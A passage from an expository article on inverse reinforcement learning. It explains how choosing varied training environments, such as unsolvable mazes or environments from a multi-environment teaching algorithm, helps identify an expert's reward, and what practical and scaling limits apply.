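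They also tested a version that chooses all the environments before the first demonstration, by computing the curvature as if the reward were zero. On the uneven lists it scored 13.54, slightly worse than 12.63. On the mazes described next, it did worse than round-robin. An observer can therefore safely rule out redundant environments in advance, but should decide how to divide the demonstrations among the rest as the data come in.

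### Why unsolvable mazes were informative

The maze test used lists of 100 mazes on a seven-by-seven grid. The agent could move in four directions or wait, and it earned a reward only by waiting on one of three goal squares. Active selection without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to reach the worst-case loss that round-robin reached with 100. With a warm-up of a third of the budget, it needed about 60 to reach the same loss.

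In roughly a third of the mazes, walls cut the agent off from every goal. The active rule often chose these unsolvable mazes when the agent still had plenty of room to move. An entropy-regularised expert who cannot reach a goal chooses all actions equally often, because none of them earns anything. Uniform choices in the last period show that every action on a given square earns the same. Uniform choices one period earlier show that all the squares the agent can reach in one step earn the same. Since the agent can also wait, each square earns the same as its neighbours, so the reward is constant over the whole area the agent can reach.

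A solvable maze gives less of this evidence. The expert tends to go to a goal and wait there, so its behavior reveals little about the squares off its path. An observer might wrongly infer that some of those squares carry a reward, which would matter in a maze where the agent passes through them. The locked environment in the two-state example is informative for a related reason, because when the expert cannot improve its future, its choices reveal its preferences among immediate rewards.

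### Teaching across several environments

A teacher who already knows the true reward a machine should learn can plan even more precisely. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies this case, assuming the teacher also knows the dynamics of every training environment. The teacher can demonstrate, compare two trajectories, correct a trajectory or stop the machine partway through one. If the teacher is perfectly rational, each piece of feedback gives one or more linear inequalities that the reward must satisfy.

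They prove that unlimited feedback in one environment cannot rule out some wrong rewards whenever a second environment allows comparisons in a direction the first does not. Their algorithm therefore lists every inequality the training environments could produce. It repeatedly picks the environment that adds the most new inequalities until the chosen environments cover the list, then selects feedback within those environments in the same way.

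In tests on two kinds of grid, with 50 environments of each kind, the algorithm used an average of 4.3 environments on one and 5.5 on the other when the feedback consisted of demonstrations. The learned reward led to zero or near-zero loss in held-out environments. Randomly chosen feedback with the same budget led to larger losses.

The type of feedback also affects how precisely the reward can be identified. With only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed the reward most, because each one implies many inequalities. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed it most, because they can involve trajectories with different starting states. Potential shaping can affect these comparisons, whereas a policy only provides evidence about choices between plans with the same start, which shaping never affects. An observer who can ask the expert questions may therefore be able to reduce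 the shaping ambiguity without a second environment.

An observer who does not know the reward cannot use the whole algorithm, because the direction of each inequality depends on the reward. But an environment's dynamics alone determine which comparisons it makes possible, so the observer can still look for environments that complement each other.

### Which environments are available in practice

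Some dynamics are easy to vary. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest moving objects, adding obstacles, or observing drivers with different cars, in different places and at different times of day. Villin and colleagues give the example of a robotics laboratory that changes the position, mass or friction of the objects a robot handles. The main expense there is the skilled operator who demonstrates the task. When each new environment takes a lot of work to build, the designer can build a few at a time and choose among those.

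Researchers who study labour markets or medical treatment usually can't choose the environment, but they can use the same calculation to choose among existing records. A researcher with data on car owners in an inland town could compute whether records from the coast or from a mountain village would remove more of the ambiguity, and request only those. Variation in exogenous variables alone may remove little of the ambiguity, as in the investment model.

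The experts also have to understand the new dynamics, which is difficult because the most informative environments are often the least familiar. Suppose the expert in the two-state example moves from environment 2 to the reversed environment without noticing that the controls have changed, and so keeps the old policy. An observer who assumes the expert knows about the change has to find one reward that explains the same policy in both environments. The log-policy reward does this, and because the environments satisfy the rank condition, it is the only such reward up to a constant. The observer would conclude that staying earns 0.41 more in state 2 than in state 1, when the true difference is 1.79.

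The test for a shared reward cannot detect this mistake, because the log-policy reward fits both records perfectly. But an unchanged policy is a warning sign, because in environments that satisfy the rank condition, an expert repeats its policy exactly only if it ignores the change or has a reward that makes looking ahead pointless. The observer can give the expert time to practise, then compare early demonstrations with later ones. If the behaviour is still changing, the expert is probably still learning the dynamics, and the observer should discard those runs.

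Scale is another limit. Villin and colleagues tested only small tabular environments. Every time their algorithm adjusts the reward, it computes an optimal policy for each environment the observer has used. It also stores a matrix for each environment on the list, with one row and one column per reward parameter. Each matrix has about 60,000 entries for the mazes, and would have 2.5 billion for an environment with 10,000 states and five actions. Describing the reward with a few features makes the matrices much smaller. For larger problems, Villin and colleagues propose learning the features with a neural network and computing the curvature only for its last layer, but they have not yet tested this.
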